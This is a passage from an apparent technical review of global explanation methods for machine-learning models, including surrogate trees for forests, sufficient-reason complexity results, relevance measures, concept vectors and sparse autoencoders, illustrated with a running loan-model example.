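The three voting rules give 8 cells and 27 regions. Seventeen features with nine thresholds each would give more than 10²⁹ regions, but the algorithm can rule out most of them without examining them.

Vidal and colleagues tested the method on forests of ten trees of depth three, trained on six datasets with 7 to 17 features. Finding the shallowest tree took less than seven seconds on average. Minimising the number of leaves took about four minutes on average, and 23 minutes for a breast-cancer dataset. Running time grew exponentially with the number of features. A faster version guarantees identical decisions without searching for the smallest tree. It took 0.3 seconds on average, produced trees about 20 percent larger,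 and could process a dataset with 50 features in under a minute.

The exact trees were often too large to read. The forests had 51 leaves on average, and the shallowest trees with the same decisions had 567. Many of these leaves covered inputs that did not occur in the training data, and some covered inputs that could not occur, such as pregnant men. Vidal and colleagues removed every question that had training cases on only one side, which left 33 leaves on average. The pruned trees no longer match the forests on every input, but they averaged 80.3 percent accuracy on new cases, compared with 80.4 percent for the forests. On a credit dataset from the scoring company FICO, the forest, the exact tree with 71 leaves and the pruned tree with 16 were all 69.7 percent accurate.

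The pruned tree is the better choice for describing how the model treats its actual applicants. An auditor who suspects that a rare combination triggers a special rule needs the exact tree, because pruning removes exactly the rules that the training data never triggered. Vidal and Ferry describe newer methods between these extremes, which remove trees from a forest while preserving its decisions. One method repeatedly searches for an input on which the smaller and original forests disagree and corrects the smaller forest, until no such input remains. Another guarantees agreement only on plausible inputs.

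### Using the model's internals

Surrogate fitting can take far fewer steps than learning a rule from real outcomes, because the analyst can query the model on any input. Boix-Adserà illustrates this with a model that uses only k of its d yes/no features. Learning such a rule from noisy data is thought to take at least about d^k steps, which is a billion for three features out of a thousand. Recovering it from a trained model takes on the order of k log d + 2^k queries, or a few dozen, ignoring constant factors.

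Part of the reduction in computation comes from a simple search. The analyst takes two inputs that receive different decisions and changes half of the features in which they differ. The result shows which half contains a feature that matters, and ten such steps are enough to find one feature among a thousand. This works only if the model ignores all but a few features, so it does not work for a network that gives a tiny weight to every feature.

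For larger trees, Boix-Adserà also uses the network's internal activations. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that the value of each intermediate step of the tree is a weighted sum of the activations. For example, one step in the loan model's tree is "high income and high debt", which is 1 for applicants who meet both conditions and 0 for everyone else.

The algorithm first tests single conditions by checking whether a weighted sum of moderate size can reproduce them. It adds another condition to each one that passes, tests these longer combinations, and repeats this up to the depth of the tree. It then assembles the combinations that passed into the tree that best matches the network. The running time is polynomial if all inputs are equally common, but it can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree for other distributions.

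Access to the internals is not enough without this assumption. Koch and colleagues' 2023 result holds even if the analyst has a full description of the model, and even if that description is itself a decision tree. Boix-Adserà's algorithm is fast because the network stores the steps of the tree in a form that is easy to read out.

In the experiments, networks with 100 yes/no inputs learned random trees of depth two to five. With the widest search at each depth, the algorithm found a perfect match for 19 of the 20 networks and a 97 percent match for the other. At depth five it tested only about 0.02 percent of the possible combinations. But these networks were trained on data generated by small trees. For a network that predicts loan repayment, there may be no small tree that matches it well, and then no algorithm can find one.

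### Readable models from the start

Rudin argues that banks, courts and hospitals should avoid needing a surrogate. If a surrogate agreed with the model everywhere, they could use it and discard the original. If it agrees on 90 percent of cases, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the person affected usually can't tell whether hers is among them. Judging by the loan model, the problem is even worse, since "approve if income is high" gives an incomplete reason to everyone it correctly approves.

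A readable model also makes practical faults easier to find. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant. If clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, over half of the forms will contain an error, and a judge has little chance of noticing its effect. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is, and some judges may not know about this omission. Rudin points to a list of three rules, based only on age and past crimes, that predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS. Anyone could copy these rules, so a company would struggle to charge for them as it can for COMPAS scores.

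The usual objection to readable models is that they are less accurate. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a review, says that accuracy generally falls as readability rises, especially on complex tasks. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary when the data consist of meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1 percent. Understanding the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more.

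Recent comparisons on tabular data mostly support her. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares an explainable boosting machine, an additive model built from curves that people can inspect, with several opaque models. The explainable model scored 0.8430, the tree ensemble CatBoost 0.8439, and TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables, 0.8440. The explainable model took a tenth of a second to make predictions for 88,413 people, while TabICL took 19 minutes. In *XNNTab* (2025), a readable neural network equalled the tree ensemble XGBoost on two datasets and fell slightly behind on three others.

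Older results are less favourable. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which random forests were more accurate than the main readable method by an average of just under 5 percent. A gap of that size could matter a great deal in medicine. The same review cites a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off, but also that readable models were not inherently easier to explain.

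The most accurate readable models tend to be harder to read than a list of three rules. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, predicted numerical outcomes best. An additive model with 500 features has at least 500 curves to inspect. Single trees are short, but Vidal and Ferry note that they are rarely competitive on complex tasks, even when an algorithm finds the best possible tree.

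The type of model is therefore a poor guide to whether people can understand it. Merry and colleagues propose testing whether someone can state and verify what each part of the model does and how the parts combine. A very large regression may fail this test, while a sparse neural network may pass. They give a complete explanation of this kind for PREDICT, a model that doctors in New Zealand use to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease.

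Replacing an opaque model can change individual outcomes even if accuracy stays the same. In the cardiovascular study, the readable model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the tree ensembles, but at only 0.83 with those of the large pretrained models. Switching from a pretrained model to the readable one would therefore noticeably change many people's risk estimates, though the two are equally accurate on average. A bank that switches to a readable model can publish the new rule, but that rule does not explain the refusals its old model already made.

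An auditor, a court or a rejected applicant cannot choose which model made the decision, so Rudin's argument is strongest for the people who build or buy models. They can also use a hybrid, in which readable rules decide some cases and an opaque model decides the rest. For the loan model, the rule "refuse if income is low" would settle half of all applications. The opaque model would then handle the high earners, the only applicants for whom debt and postcode matter.

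## Sets of features that determine the decision

Three short surrogates for the loan model matched it equally well but relied on different features. An analyst can avoid such ties by asking only which features are enough to determine the model's decision, without describing the rule it applies to them. If every combination of feature values is possible, each model has exactly one minimal set of such features, and for some models this set is easy to find.

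### Sufficient, necessary and redundant features

A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values settle the decision, either for one applicant (local) or for every possible applicant (global). It is minimal if removing any one of its features makes it insufficient. The loan model has these minimal local reasons:

| Applicant | Decision | Minimal local sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, with low debt or a favoured postcode | refuse | income |
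| Low income, high debt, unfavoured postcode | refuse | income; or debt and postcode |
| High income, high debt, unfavoured postcode | refuse | debt and postcode |
| High income, low debt, unfavoured postcode | approve | income and debt |
| High income, high debt, favoured postcode | approve | income and postcode |
| High income, low debt, favoured postcode | approve | income and debt; or income and postcode |

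A feature is necessary for a decision if every sufficient reason for that decision contains it, and redundant if no minimal sufficient reason contains it. For the applicant in the last row, income is necessary and the landline is redundant. Debt and postcode are neither, because each can replace the other in a sufficient reason.

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan and colleagues prove that a feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone can reverse the decision. If it can, fixing all the other features doesn't guarantee the decision, so every sufficient reason must include it. Otherwise, the other features together form a sufficient reason without it. An investigator can therefore test whether a yes/no feature is necessary for one applicant by querying the model twice, once with the feature's actual value and once with it flipped.

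Across all possible applicants, every feature is either necessary for at least one applicant or redundant for all of them. The minimal global reason is the set of features that are necessary for at least one applicant. It includes debt because changing debt can change the decision for a high earner with an unfavoured postcode. Features that are necessary for every applicant are much rarer. Even income is not one, because changing it does not affect the decision for someone with high debt and an unfavoured postcode.

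### Many local reasons, one global reason

A single decision can have a very large number of minimal sufficient reasons. Suppose a model approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 conditions, and an applicant meets all 20. Any 10 of them form a minimal sufficient reason for her approval, so there are 184,756 such reasons. Two analysts could give her correct explanations that have no condition in common.

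A model has only one minimal global sufficient reason, because the features shared by any two global sufficient reasons are themselves sufficient. Suppose A and B are two such reasons, and two applicants, Ann and Beth, agree on every feature that A and B share. A third applicant has Ann's values for the features in A and Beth's values for the rest of B. She agrees with Ann on all of A, so she gets Ann's decision, and she agrees with Beth on all of B, so she also gets Beth's decision. Ann and Beth must therefore get the same decision. If A and B were different minimal reasons, the features they share would form a smaller sufficient set, so neither A nor B would be minimal.

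This makes the search simple. The analyst starts with all the features and tries removing each in turn, keeping a feature only if the rest would not be sufficient without it. For the loan model, this removes the landline and keeps the other three features, whatever order the analyst tries them in. With local reasons, the order matters. For an applicant with low income, high debt and an unfavoured postcode, trying to remove income first leaves debt and postcode, while trying debt and postcode first leaves only income.

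The proof assumes that the mixed applicant could exist. In the town where the residents with landlines are exactly those with high incomes, every resident's decision is determined by income, debt and postcode, and also by landline, debt and postcode. The features these sets share, debt and postcode, do not determine the decision for a resident with low debt. The proof fails here because it requires a resident with one person's income and another's landline entry, and the town has no such resident if the two people's incomes differ.

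### Changes that reverse a decision

A contrastive reason is a set of features whose change can reverse an applicant's decision. Every global sufficient reason must share at least one feature with every contrastive reason of every applicant. Otherwise, changing only features outside the sufficient reason could reverse a decision. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every contrastive reason, called a hitting set, is globally sufficient. The smallest hitting set is therefore the smallest global sufficient reason.

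Bassan and colleagues illustrate this with the contrastive reasons {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}, where the numbers stand for features. The set {2, 4} shares a feature with all three, but so do {2, 5}, {2, 6} and {1, 4}, which would give four smallest global reasons instead of one. The three sets therefore can't be the complete list of contrastive reasons for a model that accepts every combination of values.

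A complete list for such a model always contains single features. If changing features 1 and 2 together reverses a decision, changing them one after the other must reverse it at one of the two steps. The feature changed at that step is a contrastive reason on its own, either for the original input or for the input produced by the first change. In the loan model, income, debt and postcode can each reverse someone's decision alone, so a hitting set needs all three. In the town, income and landline can change only together, so a hitting set may contain either one.

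A global contrastive reason is a set of features whose values can be changed to reverse any applicant's decision. By the same relationship in reverse, it must include at least one feature from every local sufficient reason. For the loan model, income and debt form such a set, and so do income and postcode. A model can therefore have more than one smallest global contrastive reason.

### How hard it is to find the smallest reason

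Finding the smallest sufficient reason is sometimes harder for one decision than for the whole model. Bassan and colleagues combine their own proofs with earlier results for three types of model. In the table, "complete" means the problem belongs to the complexity class and is as hard as any other problem in it.

| Model | Smallest local reason | Smallest global reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
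| Neural network | complete for the second level | coNP-complete |
| Linear classifier | polynomial time | coNP-complete |

For a decision tree, an analyst can test whether a set of features is globally sufficient by comparing pairs of leaves. The set fails if two leaves give different decisions but their paths agree on every feature in the set that both test. In the loan model's tree, the set of income and debt fails because two leaves both require high income and high debt, yet one approves the loan and the other refuses it. A tree with 1,000 leaves has about 500,000 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. Because there is only one minimal global reason, the analyst can find the smallest by removing features one at a time, as long as the remaining set is still sufficient. Testing a local reason is just as easy, but finding the smallest is harder because there may be exponentially many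 minimal ones to compare.

For a neural network, even testing whether a set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete, both locally and globally. Finding the smallest local sufficient set adds a search through many candidate sets, which moves the problem to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Finding the smallest global sufficient set requires no such search. For example, if that set has more than ten features, a short proof can list eleven features and, for each one, two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different decisions.

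A linear classifier adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold. For one applicant, the analyst knows how much each feature contributes. To test whether a set of features determines the decision, she gives the other features the values least favourable to that decision and checks whether the total stays on the same side of the threshold. The smallest such set consists of the features that contribute most to keeping the total on that side.

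A global reason must pass this test for every applicant, so the analyst has to know which totals the chosen features can produce. This amounts to the subset-sum problem, which is to determine whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a target. Suppose three features are worth 3, 5 and 8 points, a landline is worth half a point, and approval requires at least 11.25 points. The landline then matters only if the other features add up to exactly 11, which 3 and 8 do. If approval required 10.25 points, the landline would never matter, because no combination of the other features adds up to 10. With hundreds of features and very large weights, no known method can always settle such questions quickly. A bank's scorecard is much easier to analyze if it uses small whole numbers, because a computer can list every total it can produce.

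The other problems show similar differences:

- Deciding whether a feature is redundant for one decision is coNP-complete for trees and linear classifiers, and harder still for neural networks. Deciding whether it is redundant for every decision takes polynomial time for trees and is coNP-complete for the other two.
- Necessity for one decision is easy to test in all three types of model. Necessity for every decision is easy to test in trees and linear classifiers, but coNP-complete for neural networks.
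- Counting how many combinations of the other features preserve the decision takes polynomial time for trees. It is #P-complete for linear classifiers and neural networks, whether the count covers one applicant or all of them.

An analyst may still be able to find a global reason for a network in practice, despite the coNP-completeness results. A neural-network verifier is a program that either proves that a property of a network holds for every input or finds an input that violates it. To test a feature, the analyst can use the verifier to check whether two copies of the network can reach different decisions when their inputs differ only in that feature. If they can, the feature belongs to the minimal global reason. A network with 60 features needs 60 such calls, each of which may take exponential time in the worst case. If the verifier runs out of time on a feature, the analyst can keep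 that feature, and the resulting set is still sufficient, though perhaps not minimal.

Verification requires the network's weights, so an investigator who can only query a large model cannot use it. Its result is also all-or-nothing, because a feature belongs to the global reason if it changes a single decision, even for a combination of values that one applicant in a billion has. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues warn that the reason may therefore include nearly every feature. If it includes 480 of the 500 features in a bank's model, the bank learns only that the other 20 never change a decision.

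### Relevance

A shorter list is possible if it only has to settle most decisions. The relevance of a set of features K is the probability that two applicants who agree on K get the same decision. The calculation draws one applicant from the population and then another from among those who match her on K. For a model that approves or refuses,

R(K) = Σₐ P(a) [pₐ² + (1 − pₐ)²]

Here a runs over the combinations of values that the features in K can take, P(a) is the share of applicants with that combination, and pₐ is their approval rate. In the loan model, two low earners always get the same decision. Two high earners are both approved with probability 9/16 and both rejected with probability 1/16, so they get the same decision with probability 0.625. The relevance of income is the average of 1 and 0.625, or about 0.81.

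| Known features | Relevance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Debt | 0.56 |
| Debt and postcode | 0.63 |
| Income | 0.81 |
| Income and debt | 0.875 |
| Income, debt and postcode | 1 |

A relevance figure means little unless it is compared with the figure for no features. For a yes/no decision, that baseline is at least 0.5, and for a model that approves 95 percent of applicants it is 0.905.

Adding debt to the income-based surrogate did not improve its fidelity, but it raises relevance from 0.81 to 0.875, because debt separates the high earners whom the model always approves from those whose outcome depends on postcode. An analyst who uses relevance to add features one at a time would therefore not stop at income.

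One minus a set's relevance is the probability that redrawing all the other features changes the decision. For debt and postcode, this probability is 0.375. Shuffling the income column changed the same share of decisions because the features here are independent.

### Why the global version is easier

Bassan and colleagues prove that adding a feature to a set never lowers the set's relevance, whatever the distribution of the data. This is because, with decisions coded as 0 and 1, a set's relevance equals that of the empty set plus twice the variance in decisions that the set explains, and knowing more about applicants cannot reduce the explained variance.

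For a single applicant, however, fixing a feature can lower the probability that a random applicant who shares the fixed features gets the same outcome. Suppose the model refuses a high earner with high debt and an unfavoured postcode. If no features are fixed, a random applicant is also refused with probability 0.625. Fixing her high income lowers this to 0.25, because the model approves most high earners. Fixing her high debt as well raises it to 0.5, and adding her postcode raises it to 1.

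These reversals make local searches unreliable. Suppose an analyst wants a set that preserves this applicant's decision with a probability of at least 0.6. Removing only debt from the three features lowers the probability to 0.5, but removing both debt and income gives 0.75. Testing one removal at a time therefore cannot show that a local set is minimal. This test does work for global sets, because if removing one feature lowers the relevance below the target, removing more features cannot raise it back to the target.

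The algorithm in *Unifying Formal Explanations* starts with all the features and repeatedly removes the one whose removal lowers relevance least, stopping when any further removal would bring relevance below the target. It takes polynomial time for decision trees with independent features, and for any model on a fixed dataset if the model runs fast. With 10,000 rows and 100 features, the analyst runs the model 10,000 times, then regroups the rows by the remaining features at most 5,050 times. Finding a minimal local set is NP-hard for decision trees, even when all inputs are equally likely, and for neural networks and tree ensembles on a fixed dataset.

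When exceptions are allowed, the minimal global reason is no longer unique. With a target of 0.875, income and debt form a minimal set, and so do income and postcode. With a target of 0.6, income alone is enough, but debt and postcode also form a minimal set, so a minimal set may not be the shortest explanation. Bassan and colleagues give a model in which the number of minimal sets grows exponentially with the number of features.

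If the features are independent, relevance is also supermodular, meaning that a feature adds at least as much to a set as to any of its subsets. For example, debt adds 0.03 to the relevance of the empty set, 0.06 once income is known, and 0.125 once both income and postcode are known. This follows from the functional ANOVA decomposition, in which adding a feature to a set brings in its main effect and its interactions with the features already there. A larger set allows more interactions, and none of these terms can lower the explained variance.

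Bassan and colleagues use this property to bound how much larger the set found by forward selection can be than the smallest set. Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that raises relevance most. The bound depends on the number of rows in the dataset and on how strongly a feature's contribution depends on the others.

This guarantee applies to very few datasets, because it requires a fixed dataset whose features are exactly independent. Every combination of the observed values must then occur in some row. A dataset of 1,000 rows can satisfy this with at most nine features that vary, since ten would need at least 1,024 rows. With nine features, an analyst could try all 512 subsets instead. Adding features never lowers relevance even when the features are dependent, so the search by removal also works for ordinary datasets.

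### A search based on Fourier analysis

An analyst may instead fix the length of the list and ask for the most relevant set of that length. Koriche and Bounia suggest short lists because psychological research indicates that people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once. Their algorithm only needs to be able to query the model, and it assumes that the features are independent and take a limited number of values.

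They code approval as +1 and refusal as −1, and write the model as a sum of terms. For yes/no features, there is one term for each set of features, as in functional ANOVA. The energy of a term is its average squared value, and all the energies add up to 1. Koriche and Bounia prove that

R(K) = ½ (1 + energy of the terms that involve only features in K)

In the loan model, the constant term has an energy of 1/16 and income has 9/16. Debt, postcode and the four interactions have 1/16 each. For income and debt, the relevant terms are the constant, the two main effects and the interaction between them. Their energies add up to 12/16, which again gives a relevance of 0.875.

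The most relevant set is therefore the one that captures the most energy. There are usually too many terms to compute them all, but only a few can have much energy. The algorithm finds them in three steps:

1. It divides the terms into branches according to whether they involve the first feature, then the second, and so on. It estimates the total energy of each branch from pairs of queries that share the values of all the later features, and drops any branch with too little.
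2. It discards the features that contribute little energy to the terms that remain.
3. It tries every set of up to k of the remaining features and selects the one with the most energy.

With high probability, the selected set's relevance is within a tolerance ε of the best possible. The running time rises much faster with k, the number of features allowed in the explanation, and with the required precision than with the total number of features. In experiments, increasing the total from 8 to 128 multiplied the number of queries by 18, and allowing one more yes/no feature in the explanation multiplied it by about 4.2. Halving ε multiplies the number of queries by at least 16.

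Koriche and Bounia compared the Fourier search with forward selection on artificial models whose best sets they knew. In some of these models, the decision depended on whether an even number of hidden features were true, so none of those features was informative until all the others were known. The Fourier search found the best set in all 130 runs, while forward selection found it in 7 of the 120 runs with at least two hidden features.

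Another artificial model returned one class whenever a decoy feature was true, and otherwise applied the same even-or-odd rule to the hidden features. Forward selection chose the decoy and then stopped, because adding any one other feature did not help. In 28 of the 30 runs that allowed at least three features, forward selection ended with a relevance of 0.75. The Fourier search reached a relevance of 1 in all 40 runs.

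These results are evidence against forward selection, but not against removing features one at a time from the full set. Removing a hidden feature while all the others are known lowers relevance immediately, whereas removing an irrelevant feature does not. Search by removal should therefore find the hidden features in both tests, although it does not always find the best set of a given size. Koriche and Bounia did not include this method in their comparison.

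On real data, forward selection did nearly as well as the Fourier search. Koriche and Bounia trained neural networks on nine datasets, converted every feature to a yes/no value, and searched for sets of one to five features. The Fourier search found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs and forward selection in 211. The largest reported shortfall in relevance was 0.004 for the Fourier search and 0.018 for forward selection. Repeated runs of the Fourier search returned the same set for all 45 combinations of dataset and set size, while forward selection did so for 24.

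On the five datasets for which Koriche and Bounia give details in their main comparison, the Fourier search took between 4 and 41 minutes to find five features, and forward selection took a fraction of a second. For a dataset with 20 features, the Fourier search made about 35 billion queries, although 20 yes/no features allow only about a million different inputs. Querying each input once and computing every relevance exactly would have taken far less computation, and this is how they checked the results.

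The method also has difficulties when there are too many features to list every input, which is where it should be more useful. With about 60 features, a run took several hours. The energy was spread over so many features that none passed the second step, and the guarantee held only because ε was larger than any possible improvement.

Most of the experiments used a tolerance of 0.35, which is very loose because relevance lies between 0.5 and 1. In the loan model, the best pair of features has a relevance of 0.875, so this tolerance would accept a relevance of 0.525, which even the empty set reaches. The algorithm's results were much better than it guaranteed, but an auditor who needs a guarantee would have to choose a smaller tolerance and run many more queries.

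The best short lists of features also left many decisions undetermined. For a network trained on a German credit dataset, the best three features were whether the applicant had no checking account, whether the loan ran for more than 18 months, and whether savings were below 100 marks. These three had a relevance of 0.753, and the best five had only 0.783. Two applicants who matched on all five would get different decisions more than a fifth of the time. Across the nine datasets, the corresponding rate ranged from 5 to 25 percent.

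### Correlated features and fixed datasets

When features are correlated, relevance, like conditional removal, gives credit to features that the model never uses. In the town, landline ownership has the same relevance as income, 0.81. If the two agree for only nine people in ten, landline ownership still has a relevance of 0.71, compared with 0.53 for the empty set.

Treating the features as independent removes this credit, but it also changes the population. Koriche and Bounia's results include an example, though they do not remark on it. For a network trained on the COMPAS data about reoffending, the best three features they found were being over 31, having more than two prior offences, and being in the age category under 25. These features define eight groups, two of which would contain people both over 31 and under 25. The calculation gives weight to these impossible groups, so the reported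 relevance of 0.862 does not describe real defendants.

Using a fixed dataset keeps the correlations and excludes impossible people, but it can make almost any detailed feature look sufficient. If the bank's table includes a unique application number, each applicant matches only herself, so the number alone has a relevance of 1 even if the model ignores it. Income recorded to the penny could have nearly the same effect. An analyst can reduce this problem by removing identifiers, grouping numbers into broad bands, and comparing each applicant only with other people's rows.

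Even after these precautions, the dataset covers only a tiny fraction of the model's possible inputs. With 60 yes/no features, a million rows cover at most one in a trillion. Koriche and Bounia argue that a set of features chosen on so few inputs may miss interactions that appear elsewhere. A bank describing decisions about its current applicants may accept that risk, but an auditor checking whether a feature could ever change a decision needs the exact global reason.

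## Models that read images or text

In a bank's table, the income column means the same thing for every applicant, so one score or curve can describe how a model uses it. A pixel's meaning changes between photographs. The middle pixel may show a zebra in one and the sky in the next, so its average importance over a million photographs mostly reflects where photographers place their subjects. The minimal global sufficient reason is also unhelpful because it would probably contain nearly every pixel. Almost any pixel can change the model's decision on some borderline picture.

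Words keep more of their meaning from one text to another, but "interest" means different things in "interest rate" and "no interest in repaying". Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, scored the words in online comments that models had classified as hate speech or not. They made the scores comparable across comments by looking only at a fixed list of words for race, gender and religion. The scores helped identify individual biased predictions but were unreliable for choosing the fairest of several models.

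A global explanation of such a model therefore needs units that keep their meaning from one input to the next.

### Concepts that people choose

An image network converts pixels, layer by layer, into other lists of numbers, its activations. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), which looks for a concept in these activations:

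1. Collect examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random photographs.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped objects, is the concept's vector v.
4. For each photograph x of the class under study, such as zebras, calculate how fast the network's score h for that class rises as the activations a(x) move along v.
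5. Report the share of these photographs for which the score rises.

The slope in step 4 is S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v, and the TCAV score is the share of inputs with S(x) > 0. Any set of photographs yields a vector, which may be meaningless, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

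In two widely used image networks, stripes mattered for zebras and the concept "female" mattered for aprons. To check TCAV, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on captioned photographs, varying how reliably the captions named the class. They then removed the captions to find out which networks had relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. Fifty people looked at heat maps of important pixels for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

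Counting only the rises treats a concept that has no effect on the score the same as one that lowers it. Suppose a network version of the loan model reads applicants' letters, and one layer has four activations that equal the four facts about the applicant. The network then computes the score x1 · (x2 + x3 − x2·x3), which matches the loan model on yes/no values and has slopes in between. The slope for low debt is never negative, and the slope for the landline is always zero. Among approved applicants, high income has a TCAV score of 1, low debt and favoured postcode have 1/3 each, and the landline has 0. Analysts usually take a score below 0.5 to mean that a concept counts against the class, so they would wrongly conclude that low debt counts against approval and that a landline counts against it even more.

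Zero slopes also make the score unstable. If the estimated landline vector leans very slightly towards high income, the landline's score jumps from 0 to 1. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. The variance of the TCAV score may not fall with it, because inputs with zero slope can still be counted either way. The paper recommends averaging over several runs. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, instead replace the yes/no count with a smooth function of the slope.

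Neither remedy helps when concepts are correlated. If landline and income match for nine applicants in ten, letters from landline owners differ on average from random letters by 0.5 on the landline activation and 0.4 on the income activation. A vector computed from these averages points partly towards high income, so the landline gets a score of 1, the same as income.

In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this problem with a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions. They added a microscope-lens artefact, absent from the network's training data, to some of the melanoma pictures used for the audit. A linear probe, which measures how well a linear model can predict a concept from the network's activations, attributed up to 12 percent of the total importance to the artefact, and this share rose as the artefact became more closely correlated with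 melanoma. TCAV-style vectors also produced false positives.

Their own method, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's activations among all the listed concepts and the outcome together. It assigned the artefact less than 1 percent of the importance in the last two layers. In networks they trained on pictures with the artefact, that share rose to as much as 43 percent. In simulations with known answers, ICON's error in two internal layers was 0.34 and 0.22, where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement. The best of seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39, so ICON was more accurate but still misplaced a good deal of the importance.

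ICON also reports how much of the variance the listed concepts leave unexplained. If this share is large, the list may omit something the network uses, but the share doesn't show what is missing.

### Concepts that the network supplies

A sparse autoencoder produces its own list of candidate concepts. It rests on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has activations by giving each concept a direction and using only a few directions at a time. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild the activations x as a sum

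x̂ = Σⱼ zⱼ dⱼ

Each dⱼ is a learned direction, and zⱼ is the activation strength of the corresponding unit, called a latent. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|, so the autoencoder has to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping most latents at zero.

An analyst obtains a global explanation by collecting the inputs that activate each latent, labeling what they have in common, and checking whether the model's output tends to be higher or lower when the latent is active. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) applies this to a reward model, which scores chatbot answers by how much people would like them. There were too many latents for people to label, so GPT-4o, a language model, wrote the labels. One latent responds to calculations and programming, another to privacy and respectful communication, and both tend to be active in answers that people prefer.

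The penalty on active latents can distort the list. In the town where landlines and high incomes coincide, separate latents for the two would add 2 units of penalty for each high earner. A single latent halfway between the two directions would rebuild the same activations with a penalty of only 1.41 units. Training would therefore tend to produce the single latent, and an analyst could label it "high income" or "owns a landline" with equal justification.

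Training often falls short of even this optimum. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 autoencoders on artificial activations built from known directions, some of which occurred only with others. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations nearly perfectly, but none recovered all the true directions and none merged them. Most latents pointed somewhere in between, and about ten times too many were active at once.

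*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with 3,200 true directions, some common and some very rare. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions and the best recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones, so an auditor looking for a criterion that affects a small minority would probably miss it.

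They also trained autoencoders on the activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, and compared them with versions in which some parts stayed at or near their random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for how well labels predicted when a latent was active, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's knowledge, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that the latents match anything the network uses. The tests may be at fault. Chanin (2026) audited six common quality tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found that two, at some settings, give autoencoders lower scores the longer the autoencoders are trained.

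The list of latents also depends on the random numbers used at the start of training. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that many individual latents do not reappear in a second run, although groups of them cover the same subspace in both runs. In the loan example, one run might produce latents for income and debt, and another run two different mixtures of income and debt. Both pairs carry the same information, but someone reading the labels would infer different criteria. Even latents with nearly the same direction in both runs may affect the output differently, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends comparing the effects of removing them as well as their directions.

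Autoencoders also leave part of the activity unexplained. Researchers reported that theirs explained at least 65 percent of the variance in a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that published figures of this kind measure different quantities, so readers cannot compare them directly.

An auditor can treat a latent as a hypothesis about a criterion the model uses, and test it by switching the latent off and seeing which decisions change. *Position* (2025) recommends sparse autoencoders mainly for discovering concepts that nobody had thought to look for. They suit that purpose because each discovery can be tested separately. Finding no latent for a suspected criterion is much less informative than finding one, since the autoencoder may have missed it.

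### Written rules for language-model judges

Many companies use a language model as a judge that decides, for example, whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for describing such a judge's criteria as written rules, using only query access to the judge.

The method begins with local explanations. In one example, a judge wrongly applied the label "harmful" to a question about cutting the heads off fish for cooking. A second language model proposes reasons for and against the label. LIME, a method that scores words by removing some of them and observing how the output changes, finds the words that affected the decision. Another language model then discards any reason that these words do not support. The result is an explanation such as "harmful because of cutting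 off heads, despite a culinary context".

The method then combines thousands of these reasons into a shorter set. It groups similar reasons, and a language model suggests several labels for each group. A program called FactReasoner estimates how likely each reason is to imply each label, and the method keeps the label that most reasons imply. After several rounds, it writes rules of the form "harmful if A, despite B or C". Such a rule applies to a text that contains A and at least one of B and C.

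This format cannot express every criterion, because each rule has only one supporting reason. For the loan model, one rule would be "approve if income is high, despite high debt or an unfavoured postcode". The rule correctly covers high earners with one of these disadvantages, but it also covers those with both, whom the model rejects.

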